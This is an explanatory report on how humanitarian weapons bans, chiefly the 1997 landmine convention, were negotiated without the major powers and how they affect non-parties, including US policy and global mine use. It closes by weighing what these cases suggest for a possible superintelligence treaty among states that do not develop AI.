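# Weapons bans made without the major military powers, and what they suggest about a superintelligence treaty among non-developers

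## What humanitarian disarmament treaties are and how they are meant to affect states outside them

Humanitarian disarmament means banning a weapon because of the harm it does to people, rather than to balance the forces of rival states. It has produced three main treaties so far: the 1997 convention on antipersonnel landmines, the 2008 convention on cluster munitions (bombs, rockets and shells that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area) and the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The United States, Russia and China have joined none of them, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban.

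A treaty binds only the states that accept it, but some people still support banning a weapon without the states that hold most of it. They argue that a ban creates stigma, or shared disapproval, which damages the reputation of states and firms that possess, make or use the weapon, including states that never signed. Critics reply that states keep the weapons they think they need, and that a ban among states with no such need is symbolic.

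### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for making treaties. Negotiators first adopt a text, which at an international conference requires the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Governments can then sign. If a treaty requires ratification, as the weapons bans do, signing does not yet bind a state to the prohibitions. A state that has signed must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

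A signatory formally agrees to be bound by a treaty when it ratifies it, usually after its parliament has approved. A state that never signed can agree to be bound in a single step, called accession. A treaty takes effect on the date it enters into force. Its text sets the condition for this, commonly a number of ratifications. Negotiators adopted the landmine convention in September 1997, for example, and it entered into force in March 1999. A party is a state that has agreed to be bound and for which the treaty is in force. Every other state is a non-party, including one that has signed but not ratified.

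Under the United Nations convention, a treaty creates obligations for a non-party only if that state consents expressly and in writing. The convention does not rule out that a treaty rule can also come to bind non-parties as customary international law, which consists of general practices that states accept as law. Even then, international lawyers generally accept that a state is not bound if it objected openly and persistently while the rule was forming.

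### Consensus forums and the way around them

Governments have often taken weapons questions to consensus forums, where any single member can block a decision. A 2005 United Nations legal opinion defined consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". The two forums relevant here are the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body in Geneva, and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with 128 parties, to which states can add protocols on particular weapons.

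Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for the landmine ban, argued in a 2022 report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic that the consensus rule favours powerful states. A major power can object at little risk, while a small state that does so may alienate allies it depends on. The major powers seem to have recognised this advantage. *From Landmines to Algorithms* (Kamnerdrat, 2026), a paper on the Thai foreign ministry's website, reports that when landmines came up in the 1990s, the United States, France and the United Kingdom preferred the Conference on Disarmament because it worked by consensus.

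The veto was decisive again in November 2026, when CCW parties met to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m. on the last night, the draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and by 3:30 they had been removed. The conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of unsettled legal status. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that advocates such rules, but *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reported the same outcome. It also quoted the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the result a "significant achievement".

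Treaty law does not require consensus, so states that want a stronger text can negotiate outside forums that do. Sympathetic governments negotiated the landmine and cluster munitions conventions at conferences they convened themselves. The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted by majority to set up the conference that negotiated the nuclear ban. All three negotiations had a deadline and a two-thirds rule for matters of substance, and Human Rights Watch puts their length at seven to 15 months. Only governments that had already endorsed a declaration in favour of a ban could take full part in the landmine and cluster munitions conferences, which made it hard to join the talks in order to stall them. Neither of those conferences needed a vote in the end, but one state voted against the nuclear text in 2017, and its objection would have blocked the text under a consensus rule.

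This method gives the weapon's main holders little reason to sign, so supporters need to explain how a treaty can affect states that took no part in making it.

### The delegitimization argument

Delegitimization is the strategy of changing how people see a weapon, then banning it in law, so that its holders come under pressure to give it up. In *On Theories of Change*, Heather Williams (2026), a sceptic, reconstructs the strategy in detail as a chain of causes and examines the assumptions behind it. Williams directs a nuclear policy programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and attended three of the conferences that led to the nuclear ban.

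Campaigners begin by shifting attention from how a weapon serves a state to how it harms people, and by showing where governments' behaviour contradicts their claims about the weapon. In the landmine campaign, Kamnerdrat writes, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) published their own technical assessments to dispute that mines were militarily necessary, and used field data from Cambodia to show that most of the casualties were civilians.

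Governments that accept the new description then write it into law. Beatrice Fihn, who led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the purpose was to "codify the stigma". A treaty makes disapproval more precise because it defines what counts as a breach and gives other states an agreed basis for complaint.

Domestic pressure pushes some governments to negotiate a ban. The treaty then gives citizens and legislators in states that kept the weapon a standard to hold their leaders to. Williams observes that the strategy therefore puts pressure mainly on democracies. The Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt, a leading supporter of the nuclear ban, accepts this and considers it natural, since progress on human rights also tends to come from open debate. As more states join, supporters expect a norm cascade, in which many states adopt a rule quickly because others have done so.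 Eventually, they expect a customary rule that puts pressure on every state that still has the weapon.

Nuclear-armed states and their allies defend a different sequence, which they call step-by-step. In it, relations between rivals improve first, and governments then reassess what forces they need, negotiate reductions that each side can verify, and carry them out. Williams sees a strong historical case that this approach produced most of the progress to date, including a fall of roughly 90 per cent in the world's nuclear forces, but sees no clear way to get from small arsenals to none with it.

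The underlying disagreement between the two camps is about why states keep a weapon. A change in attitudes can reduce a weapon's value if that value comes largely from status and habit. But if the weapon does a military job that nothing else can do, disapproval only adds a drawback to something the state still wants. Williams notes that states have been reluctant to abandon such weapons until something similar or better was available.

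Williams also doubts three assumptions in the delegitimization argument: that law drives disarmament, that states without a weapon can influence those that have it, and that once some holders disarm, the others will follow. If the last assumption is wrong, a successful ban could leave democracies without nuclear weapons while authoritarian governments keep theirs. Kmentt, who supports the ban, partly answers these doubts by presenting it as one necessary step among many, which lays the legal groundwork for disarmament when the holders are ready. Williams replies that nobody has explained how the ban would interact with the other things that might make them ready.

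### The norm life cycle and its tipping point

The idea of a cascade comes from political science. In 1998 Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, whose work Williams and Kamnerdrat both draw on, described a three-stage life cycle of norms, or shared standards of appropriate behaviour. In the first stage, emergence, "norm entrepreneurs" (people and organisations strongly committed to a cause) persuade a first group of governments. In the second, the cascade, those governments and their NGO partners press the rest to follow, using praise, censure and sometimes material rewards or sanctions. Leaders go along because they want legitimacy, want their state to belong, or care what others think of them. In the third, internalization, compliance becomes habit and debate stops, as it largely has over women's right to vote.

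A tipping point separates a norm's emergence from its cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink found that it rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm. By 1930, 82 years after the women's suffrage campaign began in 1848, 20 states had adopted women's suffrage, about a third of those that existed then. About 48 more followed in the next 20 years, when governments acted even where no domestic movement was pressing them. In May 1997, the number of states supporting a landmine ban reached about 60, again roughly a third, and more than 120 signed the convention that December.

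It also matters which states adopt the norm. Some are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them, others because of their moral standing. France and Britain, which both produced mines, may well have been critical to the landmine ban in the first sense, while a country that had never made or used mines was not. Not every critical state has to join, since the cascade happened even though the United States stayed out. A treaty can also reach the numerical threshold without including the critical states. The nuclear ban has more than 70 parties, above the threshold of a third of the UN's 193 members (about 64), but none of them possesses a nuclear weapon.

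Petrova, who studied the early spread of the landmine and cluster munitions bans, goes further and argues that new norms can take off because of great-power opposition, in a cascade that NGOs and leading states engineer. If she is right, the absence of the major powers is not always a handicap at the start, but those powers may still not change their behavior later. The life-cycle model is little help in predicting whether they will. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledged that scholars could not yet explain why tipping occurs or predict when it would, and many norms never reach that point.

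### Five channels to a non-party, and how to test them

People often use "stigma" to cover several different ways a ban could affect states outside it. The table separates five of them and lists the evidence that would count for and against each.

| Channel | How a ban could reach a non-party | Evidence that it is at work | Evidence that it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Other governments and the public condemn those who hold or use the weapon | Officials deny or justify its use, and cut back although their forces still want it | Officials use it openly and pay no diplomatic price |
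| Allies' legal limits | Parties must not assist with banned acts, so they refuse to store, move or plan for the weapon | The non-party changes joint plans, bases or stockpiles to suit an ally | Allies find exceptions and joint operations go on as before |
| Finance and suppliers | Banks, investors and manufacturers withdraw from production | A producer stops and cites the ban or its investors, and the state struggles to replace it | Other producers fill the gap, or the firm left because orders had dried up |
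| Domestic politics | Campaigners, legislators or courts inside the non-party use the treaty as a standard | A law, budget or export rule restricts the weapon, and its backers invoke the ban | Nobody with influence raises the treaty, or leaders ignore them at no cost |
| Custom | General practice accepted as law comes to bind non-parties too | Non-parties refrain and say that the law requires it | Non-parties use the weapon and assert a legal right to do so |

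The distinction between practical obstacles and political pressure matters most for governments that care little about disapproval. An ally's refusal to store a weapon, or the loss of the only factory that makes a component, can still constrain them. The effects of reputation and domestic politics depend much more on who is in power and how freely people can criticise the government.

What governments say about a weapon should also be assessed separately from what they do with it. Finnemore and Sikkink pointed out that norms lead governments to explain their conduct. When American officials argued that they had to keep using mines in South Korea, they showed that they recognised the emerging norm, because otherwise they would have had nothing to explain. Such explanations are good evidence that disapproval exists but weak evidence of restraint, since a government can explain why it uses a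 weapon and keep using it.

A change in conduct, on the other hand, can make a ban look more influential than it was. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2022 that many of the 47 non-parties with stocks of cluster munitions were phasing them out, and took this as a sign of stronger norms. Stigma could explain this, but so could ageing stockpiles or better weapons. Stigma is a more likely explanation if the change came after the campaign began, if officials cited the ban when they had no audience to please, and above all if the armed forces lost something they still wanted. War is the hardest test, because it makes the weapon more valuable while the legal and moral arguments stay the same.

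A ban is merely symbolic for states outside it if they keep buying, storing and using the weapon without changing their plans, their suppliers or the reasons they give. It may still have a large effect on its members. Human Rights Watch credits the landmine convention with the destruction of more than 55 million mines.

### Why the question now extends to superintelligence

Campaigners and researchers have begun to ask whether a similar treaty could restrain superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so almost every other government, much like a state without nuclear weapons, is exposed to what others build and has little say in it. Some proposals are for agreements that these governments could make among themselves. Kamnerdrat, writing about military AI, looks to the landmine convention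 as a precedent for middle powers, states with diplomatic or economic weight that are not leading military powers. But landmine injuries were visible, Kamnerdrat notes, whereas the harm from autonomous weapons was still largely a prediction, which allowed opponents to call the campaign against them alarmist. The difficulty is greater for superintelligence because no one has built it yet, so there are no survivors to testify at a conference and no stockpile to destroy. The technology that might lead to it also has civilian uses that governments want.

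## The 1997 landmine convention and how it was negotiated without the major powers

An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive that its victim sets off, for example by stepping on it or catching a tripwire, and it can still kill decades after the war ends. By the mid-1990s such mines, some costing as little as $5, lay in dozens of countries, including Afghanistan, Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique. The US State Department estimated that they killed or maimed more than 26,000 people a year, according to Holly Burkhalter, who coordinated the American campaign for a ban and wrote about it for the Institute for Policy Studies.

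Nobody knew how many mines there were. President Clinton spoke of 85 million in 1994, and the White House's *Banning Anti-Personnel Landmines* (1997) gave an estimate of 100 million in 64 countries. Finland, which wanted to keep its own mines, disputed the figures in common use. The evidence about the victims was firmer. The field data from Cambodia showed that most were civilians, and campaigners also had the accounts of aid workers who dealt with the injured every day. Kamnerdrat describes how Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights used this material to present mines as a public health crisis, which took the subject out of defence ministries' control.

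A group of NGOs founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in 1992, and by mid-1997 it had more than 1,000 member organisations in 54 countries. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also called for a total ban. It rarely criticises governments by name, but it had contacts among military officers that the NGOs often lacked, and it directly addressed the military case for mines. In a 1996 study, quoted in teaching material from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, the ICRC concluded that the "appalling humanitarian consequences" of mines far outweighed their limited military usefulness.

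### From the failed review to the signing ceremony

Campaigners first tried to get a ban through the CCW. Its 1980 protocol on mines restricted how states could use them but did not cover production, stockpiling or use in civil wars. Governments began revising it in Vienna in late 1995 and finished in Geneva on 3 May 1996. More than 40 states already supported a total ban, but the conference made decisions by consensus, and Burkhalter writes that opponents such as India and China used this rule to weaken the result. The revised protocol covered civil wars and provided for an eventual end to "dumb" mines, which stay active indefinitely, but it hardly restricted "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time.

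Some governments had expected this outcome. In *Washington's response to the Ottawa Land Mines Process*, Kirkey writes that the search for an alternative started on 19 January 1996, when eight states, including Canada, Norway, Austria and Mexico, began meeting with the ICRC and the ICBL while the review was still going on. As the review closed, Canada announced a conference of pro-ban states, to be held in Ottawa that October. American officials wanted any declaration from the conference to be non-binding, and one dismissed the idea of a deadline as "wholly artificial".

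At the end of that conference, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a ban. The ICRC, the UN secretary-general and the ICBL supported the invitation at once, but the invitation surprised the governments at the conference. Only about 50 had publicly endorsed a ban by then. Axworthy later admitted he had been "unsure of the results".

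*An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, by Maslen and Herby (1998), two members of the ICRC's delegation, gives the most detailed account of what followed. The dates and numbers in the table come from it, except for attendance at Oslo, which comes from *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, a conference report by the journalist Jo-Anne Velin (1997).

| Date | Place | States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
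| 3–5 October 1996 | Ottawa | 50 participants, 24 observers | Canada issues its challenge |
| 12–14 February 1997 | Vienna | 111 | States discuss the contents of a treaty; Austria revises its first draft |
| 24–25 April 1997 | Bonn | 121 | States disagree about verification |
| 24–27 June 1997 | Brussels | 156 | 97 states sign a declaration sending Austria's third draft to Oslo |
| 1–18 September 1997 | Oslo | 90 participants, 32 observers | The conference adopts the convention |
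| 3–4 December 1997 | Ottawa | 121 signatories | The convention opens for signature |

Other accounts, including Kirkey's, count 122 signatories. Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified at the ceremony. Negotiators compromised on requiring 40 ratifications for the convention to take effect. The ICRC pointed out that the 1949 Geneva Conventions had needed only two, while some governments wanted more than 40 because they saw a security risk in giving up mines. The convention entered into force on 1 March 1999, less than two and a half years after Axworthy's challenge.

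### How the process protected the draft

Governments had to endorse the Brussels declaration, which committed them to a comprehensive ban, before they could negotiate at Oslo. Russia and India came only as observers. China had stayed away from the process almost entirely.

The two-thirds rule shaped the bargaining even though the conference never voted. Velin reports that Jakob Selebi, the South African ambassador who chaired it, and the chairs of the smaller groups judged where most delegations stood and moved on. Because the Austrian draft was the starting point, a state that wanted an exception needed the support of two-thirds of the participants, so slightly more than a third could block it. African states made up about a third of the participants, and some of them, such as Angola and Mozambique, were among the most heavily mined countries. By staying together, they prevented any major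 concession to the United States.

NGOs took part in ways unusual for arms control. The ICBL wrote its own draft treaty, and Austria's text adopted parts of it. At Oslo the ICBL was officially an observer, but Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands each had an NGO representative on their delegation. Some of these representatives negotiated on their government's behalf. A US negotiator quoted by Human Rights Watch called the result "a free for all". The campaign got the treaty to require parties that can afford it to support the social and economic reintegration of mine survivors, but it failed to get a numerical limit on the mines that states could keep for training.

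Supporters kept the text short partly by accepting weak verification, after one of the hardest arguments of the negotiations. Germany wanted checks similar to those in other disarmament treaties, while Mexico at first opposed verification altogether. The ICRC said that governments should not let the question delay the ban, since states had largely respected earlier bans on particular weapons that had no verification. In *Closing In on a Landmine Ban*, Wurst gives another reason for the light approach: a few hundred illegal mines would do far less damage to this treaty than one secret nuclear explosion would to a nuclear test ban.

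Under the compromise, parties report each year on their stocks and mined areas, and a majority of them can send a fact-finding mission to a state they suspect of a breach. A senior diplomat who was not at the Oslo conference told Velin that these measures could not work for production, transfers or stockpiles, because mines are easy to make, smuggle and hide.

### What the United States asked for at Oslo

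After the first Ottawa conference, the United States attended the talks only as an observer and argued for negotiating in the Conference on Disarmament instead. On 18 August 1997, two weeks before the Oslo conference opened, it announced that it would participate fully. It then asked for several changes. Burkhalter says it presented them as a package that the others had to accept whole.

The first was an exception for Korea. Clinton argued in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters* (1997) that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a million North Korean soldiers 27 miles from Seoul, and needed mines to slow an invasion until reinforcements arrived. He added that those mines lay in marked fields in a zone without villages, so they were not causing the harm the treaty was meant to end.

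American negotiators also wanted to keep "mixed" systems, which scatter antitank mines together with antipersonnel mines that stop enemy soldiers from clearing a path on foot. The White House's *Landmines and Anti-Tank Munitions* (1997) states that these mines were set to destroy themselves after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and reports that only one of 32,000 antipersonnel mines tested missed its set time, by an hour. The draft already allowed antitank mines to carry anti-handling devices, which explode when someone tampers with the mine. The United States proposed allowing these devices to be "near" the mine as well, so that its antipersonnel mines would qualify as anti-handling devices. One negotiator told Velin that this was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow".

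The United States also wanted a right to withdraw if it was attacked. It eventually dropped the Korean exception and asked instead to let parties put off some of their obligations for nine years, which would have allowed it to keep mines in Korea while it looked for substitutes. The Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, spoke with Clinton by telephone about a possible deal in which Washington would drop every request except a long delay. The ICBL and the firmest pro-ban governments denounced the idea.

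On 16 September the conference granted an American request for a 24-hour pause, according to the official report in the ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines* (1997). The head of the US delegation, Eric Newsom, used the time to look for support and found too little. The United States withdrew its proposals without forcing a vote it would have lost, and the conference agreed on the text the next day.

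Australia, Germany, Spain and Japan had been willing to accommodate some of the American requests. Most of the others, especially the heavily mined countries, wanted a ban without exceptions. They had reason to think one exception would lead to more, since Venezuela was also asking to use mines in "exceptional situations" that threatened its security. Delegates also told Velin that China and Russia would not sign an unambiguous ban in the foreseeable future, and that weakening the text to suit the Americans would not attract them either. The Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* records Axworthy saying afterwards that the pro-ban states "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation.

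Clinton's complaint about antitank mines had some merit. The treaty permits other countries' antitank mines, even with devices that can kill a person, but bans an American system designed to become harmless within weeks. Burkhalter answers that an anti-handling device is legal only if it reacts to deliberate interference, while an antipersonnel mine lying beside an antitank mine kills anyone who steps on it. But Burkhalter concedes that the parties had not settled which acts count as deliberate. Burkhalter also argues more broadly that the norm would weaken if rich countries could exempt their advanced mines while poor countries had to give up cheap ones.

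Governments and campaigners disagreed about whether a ban without the main producers was worth having. Clinton said that the problem would continue until producers stopped making and selling mines. Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, called an agreement without them "senseless". The ICRC had replied to this argument in Vienna by citing two older bans. Two major powers voted against the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, and many states took decades to ratify the 1925 ban on using poison gas in war, yet most states came to observe both. Wurst argued that every state that joined would stop importing mines, so producers outside the treaty would have fewer customers. This could limit exports, but it would not stop a country from making mines for its own army.

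### How France and Britain came to join

France and Britain at first shared the American preference for the Conference on Disarmament. In France, the NGO Handicap International organised public anger about civilian injuries until, in Kamnerdrat's account, the government dropped its support for the stalled Geneva talks and backed the Ottawa process. Before its 1997 election, Britain had reclassified one antipersonnel mine as a "runway denial mine", which campaigners saw as an attempt to get around a future ban. The Labour government that took office that May joined the negotiations and promised to sign. Its foreign secretary, Robin Cook, gave part of the credit to Diana, Princess of Wales, who had drawn attention to mine victims and who died the day before the Oslo conference opened.

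Domestic pressure was effective in both France and Britain, but joining also required less of them than it would have of the United States. Both had recently renounced production, and neither had an equivalent of the Korean border to defend. They could keep their antitank mines, and Wurst thought that many supporters would have left the process if the treaty had banned those. Most of their allies were also taking part, since 13 of NATO's 16 members signed the Brussels declaration. Both governments still sought agreements through the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. France wanted it to ban transfers of mines, and Britain kept pressing for a ban that would include the major producers.

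### What the convention says

The final text, which UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, publishes in full, is short for a disarmament treaty. It has 22 articles, while the convention on chemical weapons is 172 pages long.

Article 2 defines an antipersonnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and able to injure or kill. The 1996 CCW protocol put "primarily" before "designed", and the ICRC feared that a government could escape the rules by claiming that a mine had another main purpose. Austria removed the word in its second draft of the convention. The definition depends on how a device works, so it includes homemade bombs that a victim sets off. It excludes mines that a soldier detonates by remote command and mines that a vehicle sets off, even those with anti-handling devices.

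Under Article 1, parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, or to assist, encourage or induce anyone else to do so. The ban on assistance matters to US allies because their soldiers may serve beside forces that use mines. Canada declared when it ratified that just taking part in a UN operation with such forces would not count as assistance. Its implementing law allows joint operations as long as Canadians do not actively assist in the banned act. NATO members also disagreed about whether American mines could pass through their territory, because the definition of "transfer" can be read as covering either any movement of mines or only movement that includes handing over ownership.

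Parties may keep mines to train people in detection and clearance, but only the "minimum number absolutely necessary". Most delegations at Oslo took this to mean a couple of thousand at most, although Germany spoke of "thousands, not tens of thousands". Each party must destroy the rest of its stockpile within four years of the convention entering into force for that state. Austria's first draft had allowed one year, and its second draft three years.

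Clearing mines from the ground takes much longer, and the negotiators did not want to put off the worst-affected countries with a deadline they could not meet. Each party has ten years to clear its territory and can then ask the other parties for extensions of up to ten years at a time, which they grant by majority vote. Britain wanted an exception for land of little economic value, with the Falkland Islands in mind, but the final text requires parties to clear all mined areas under their control.

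Article 19 forbids reservations, which are statements a state makes when joining a treaty to exempt itself from a rule or change how the rule applies to it. The first Austrian draft already included this provision. At Oslo, several states tried and failed to delete it or suspend it during armed conflict. A government therefore cannot join and keep a national exception, but it can still declare how it interprets an ambiguous rule, as Canada did.

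Withdrawal was harder to settle. Austria's first draft let a state leave on 90 days' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. Some governments wanted no right to leave, because a state would be most likely to leave during a war, when the ban mattered most. Article 20 lets any party withdraw if it explains its reasons in full, and the withdrawal takes effect after six months. If the state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it stays bound until the conflict ends, which is nearly the opposite of what the United States had asked for.

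The rule gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave early. It can lawfully lay mines if it gives notice in peacetime and stays at peace for six months, but if it waits until it is attacked, it remains bound by the ban until the war ends. In 2025, five European states announced that they intended to leave, according to Stohl of the Stimson Center, a security think tank.

### Why the negotiations succeeded

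The campaign's choice of forum made a large difference. Governments had much the same casualty evidence in Geneva in May 1996 as in Oslo 16 months later, and many of the same organisations were lobbying them, but they produced a weak protocol in Geneva and a total ban in Oslo. The organisers had replaced consensus with voting, set a deadline and excluded opponents from the decision. These changes explain the strength of the text better than its support, because a conference of sympathisers can agree on strong rules without persuading anyone else. But the campaign also persuaded many governments, and support grew from about 50 states to more than 120 in 14 months.

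Visible victims gave the campaign much of its force, and Maslen and Herby list the media attention after Diana's death among the reasons for success at Oslo. But suffering at home cannot have been the main motive for most governments, because nearly three-quarters of the states expected to sign were unaffected by mines, according to the Arms Control Association. Some of those governments may have acted out of sympathy or concern for their reputation. Japan, whose security rested on its alliance with the United States, signed that December after Foreign Minister Keizo Obuchi said it would be contradictory to help clear mines in Cambodia while rejecting the treaty.

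The military value of mines was disputed. Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, supported a ban, and James Hollingsworth, a former US commander in Korea, questioned whether mines were useful even there. The White House replied that mixed mines had protected the flank of an American corps in the Gulf War. Both sides could be right, because the value of a mine depends on what an army has to defend and what other defences it has. A state with no hostile neighbour and no plans to fight a land war gave up little by accepting the ban.

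The expected refusals fit this explanation well. Besides the United States, Russia and China, the Arms Control Association named India and Pakistan, Greece and Turkey, North and South Korea, and Israel, Egypt, Syria, Iran and Iraq. Most of these states faced a rival across a land border. They had heard the same arguments and seen the same pictures of victims as everyone else, so their security situation explains their decision better than the skill of the campaign does. But not all of them refused. According to Burkhalter, every NATO member except the United States and Turkey had signed by mid-2000, so Greece had signed even though its rival Turkey had not.

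## The United States and other states outside the landmine convention

The United States refused to sign the landmine convention but followed many of its rules for most of the next 25 years. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, writes that the country used antipersonnel mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, produced no new ones, transferred none until 2024 and led the world in funding mine clearance. Supporters of weapons bans have no better example of a major power that seemed to follow a treaty it had rejected. The example is weaker now, because Washington sent mines to Ukraine in 2024 and lifted most limits on its own forces a year later.

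### American policy from Clinton to Trump

The United States was the first country to call for the "eventual elimination" of antipersonnel mines, according to the *United States* profile by Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, the research arm of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. American policy on these mines has changed five times since Clinton left office.

| Policy | Use by US forces | Production and stocks | Joining the convention |
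|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 1998 | To end outside Korea by 2003, except in mixed systems | No production since 1997 | By 2006, if the Pentagon found alternatives |
| Bush, 2004 | Self-destructing mines anywhere; no persistent mines after 2010 | New self-destructing mines allowed | No intention of joining |
| Obama, 2014 | Korea only | No production or acquisition | A long-term aim |
| Trump, 2020 | Self-destructing mines anywhere | New self-destructing mines allowed | No intention of joining |
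| Biden, 2022 | Korea only | No production; destruction of stocks not needed for Korea | A long-term aim |
| Trump, 2025 | Self-destructing mines anywhere | New self-destructing mines allowed; destruction of faulty mines only | Not mentioned |

Bush made the most lasting change to US landmine policy. Clinton's policy, like the convention, had distinguished antipersonnel mines from antitank mines. Bush instead distinguished persistent ("dumb") mines from self-destructing ("smart") ones, and gave up only the persistent ones. Every later administration has kept that commitment.

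Obama's review took five years. Just Security reported that the administration announced the first results in June 2014, on the last day of a conference of the convention's parties in Mozambique, and said it was "diligently" looking for a way to join, but it never took a formal step towards joining. Trump's first administration dropped the goal of joining in January 2020, when the Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) justified mines by citing long-term competition between major powers. The European Union called the use of mines anywhere "completely unacceptable".

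Biden returned to Obama's approach in June 2022 and promised not to help anyone outside Korea do what the convention prohibits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy*, an official said at the time that the United States had about 3 million antipersonnel mines, but did not say how many were needed to defend South Korea.

Biden set the policy aside less than two and a half years later. On 20 November 2024 the administration announced that it would send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the convention, and on 2 December it announced a second transfer. Neither announcement gave the type or number of mines. The administration had already sent cluster munitions in 2023. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said that Russian infantry were now advancing on foot ahead of their vehicles and that Ukraine needed something to slow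 them down. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that the transfers contradicted the 2022 policy and apparently reversed an export moratorium in force since October 1992.

In his second term, Trump rescinded Biden's policy limiting American use of landmines, according to a memorandum dated 2 December 2025 from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary (Department of War, 2025). Hegseth ordered officials to recommend a new policy within 90 days and issued interim rules. Regional commanders can now authorise mines anywhere in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", notifying the secretary afterwards. Each mine must destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates it. The Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon* says that Trump also ended the programme that helps other countries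 clear mines. The memo supports a narrower reading. It rescinds a directive with the programme's name in its title, but Hegseth also asks officials to keep the United States a leader in clearing unexploded weapons.

Four months later, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026) reported that four munitions experts had identified American antitank mines in wartime photographs from a village near Shiraz, about three miles from an Iranian missile site. The convention does not cover antitank mines, but US aircraft drop this type from a dispenser called Gator, which usually carries 72 antitank mines and 22 antipersonnel mines, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026). The photographs showed no antipersonnel mines, and The Aviationist suggested that the Americans might have removed them from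 the dispensers to reduce the danger to civilians.

If US forces dropped only antitank mines, it would be striking evidence of restraint, because American rules no longer required it. The photographs can't establish whether they did. A journalist who toured the village saw only four mines, and four mines picked at random from a standard load would all be antitank mines about a third of the time. In *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), a letter to Hegseth that April, Human Rights Watch asked whether US forces had also dropped antipersonnel mines and what American policy now was. US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, had declined to comment on the photographs.

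### Use, production and casualties worldwide

Most information about other countries comes from *Landmine Monitor*, which the ICBL has published every year since 1999. The ICBL has an interest in the treaty's success, but the reports include a good deal of bad news for the campaign. Their counts of mine use and casualties are minimums because the researchers do not report from war zones.

The convention had 166 parties in late 2025, before five European members left. Another 31 states had never joined. The Monitor reports that 94 parties have finished destroying their stockpiles. Greece and Ukraine still hold mines more than 15 years after their deadlines.

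The Monitor lists twelve non-parties as producers, compared with more than 50 states that have made mines at some time. The list includes any state that has not promised to stop for good, so it overstates current production. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing mines. The 2025 edition's main findings on trade include the American shipments to Ukraine and Iran's advertising of mines for export. Greece also sent mines to Croatia, but only for destruction.

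The government forces of Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea, all non-parties to the convention, used antipersonnel mines between mid-2024 and October 2025. Myanmar's army has used them every year the Monitor has existed. Armed groups used them in 13 countries, ten of which were parties to the convention. There were also signs that Ukraine had used them. Thailand accused Cambodia of laying mines along their disputed border, but Cambodia denied this.

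Russia is the clearest case of a major power unrestrained by the ban. It has used mines extensively in Ukraine since its February 2022 invasion, causing hundreds of casualties and contaminating large areas of land, some of which is farmland according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025).

China, India and Pakistan have behaved differently from Russia in recent years, and from one another. The Monitor does not list any of their governments as a user of mines in 2024 or 2025. All three have suspended exports, and China has voted for the annual United Nations resolution that supports the convention. India still appears to be producing mines. China and Pakistan do not appear to be, but earlier editions of the Monitor reported that each had millions in storage, and an army with a large stockpile has little need for new mines. India and Pakistan both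 laid large minefields along their border during their military standoff of 2001 and 2002, once they thought war was close. The convention had been in force for almost three years by then.

Casualties fell during the convention's first 15 years and have since risen. The Monitor recorded about 9,000 people killed or injured in 1999, about 3,500 in 2013 and about 9,000 again in 2016, when the wars in Syria and Yemen were among the worst. The total was 6,279 in 2024 and at least 6,929 in 2025, the highest since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a Norwegian news report, puts the number of dead in 2025 at 1,955 or more. All these figures include victims of unexploded shells and bombs as well as mines.

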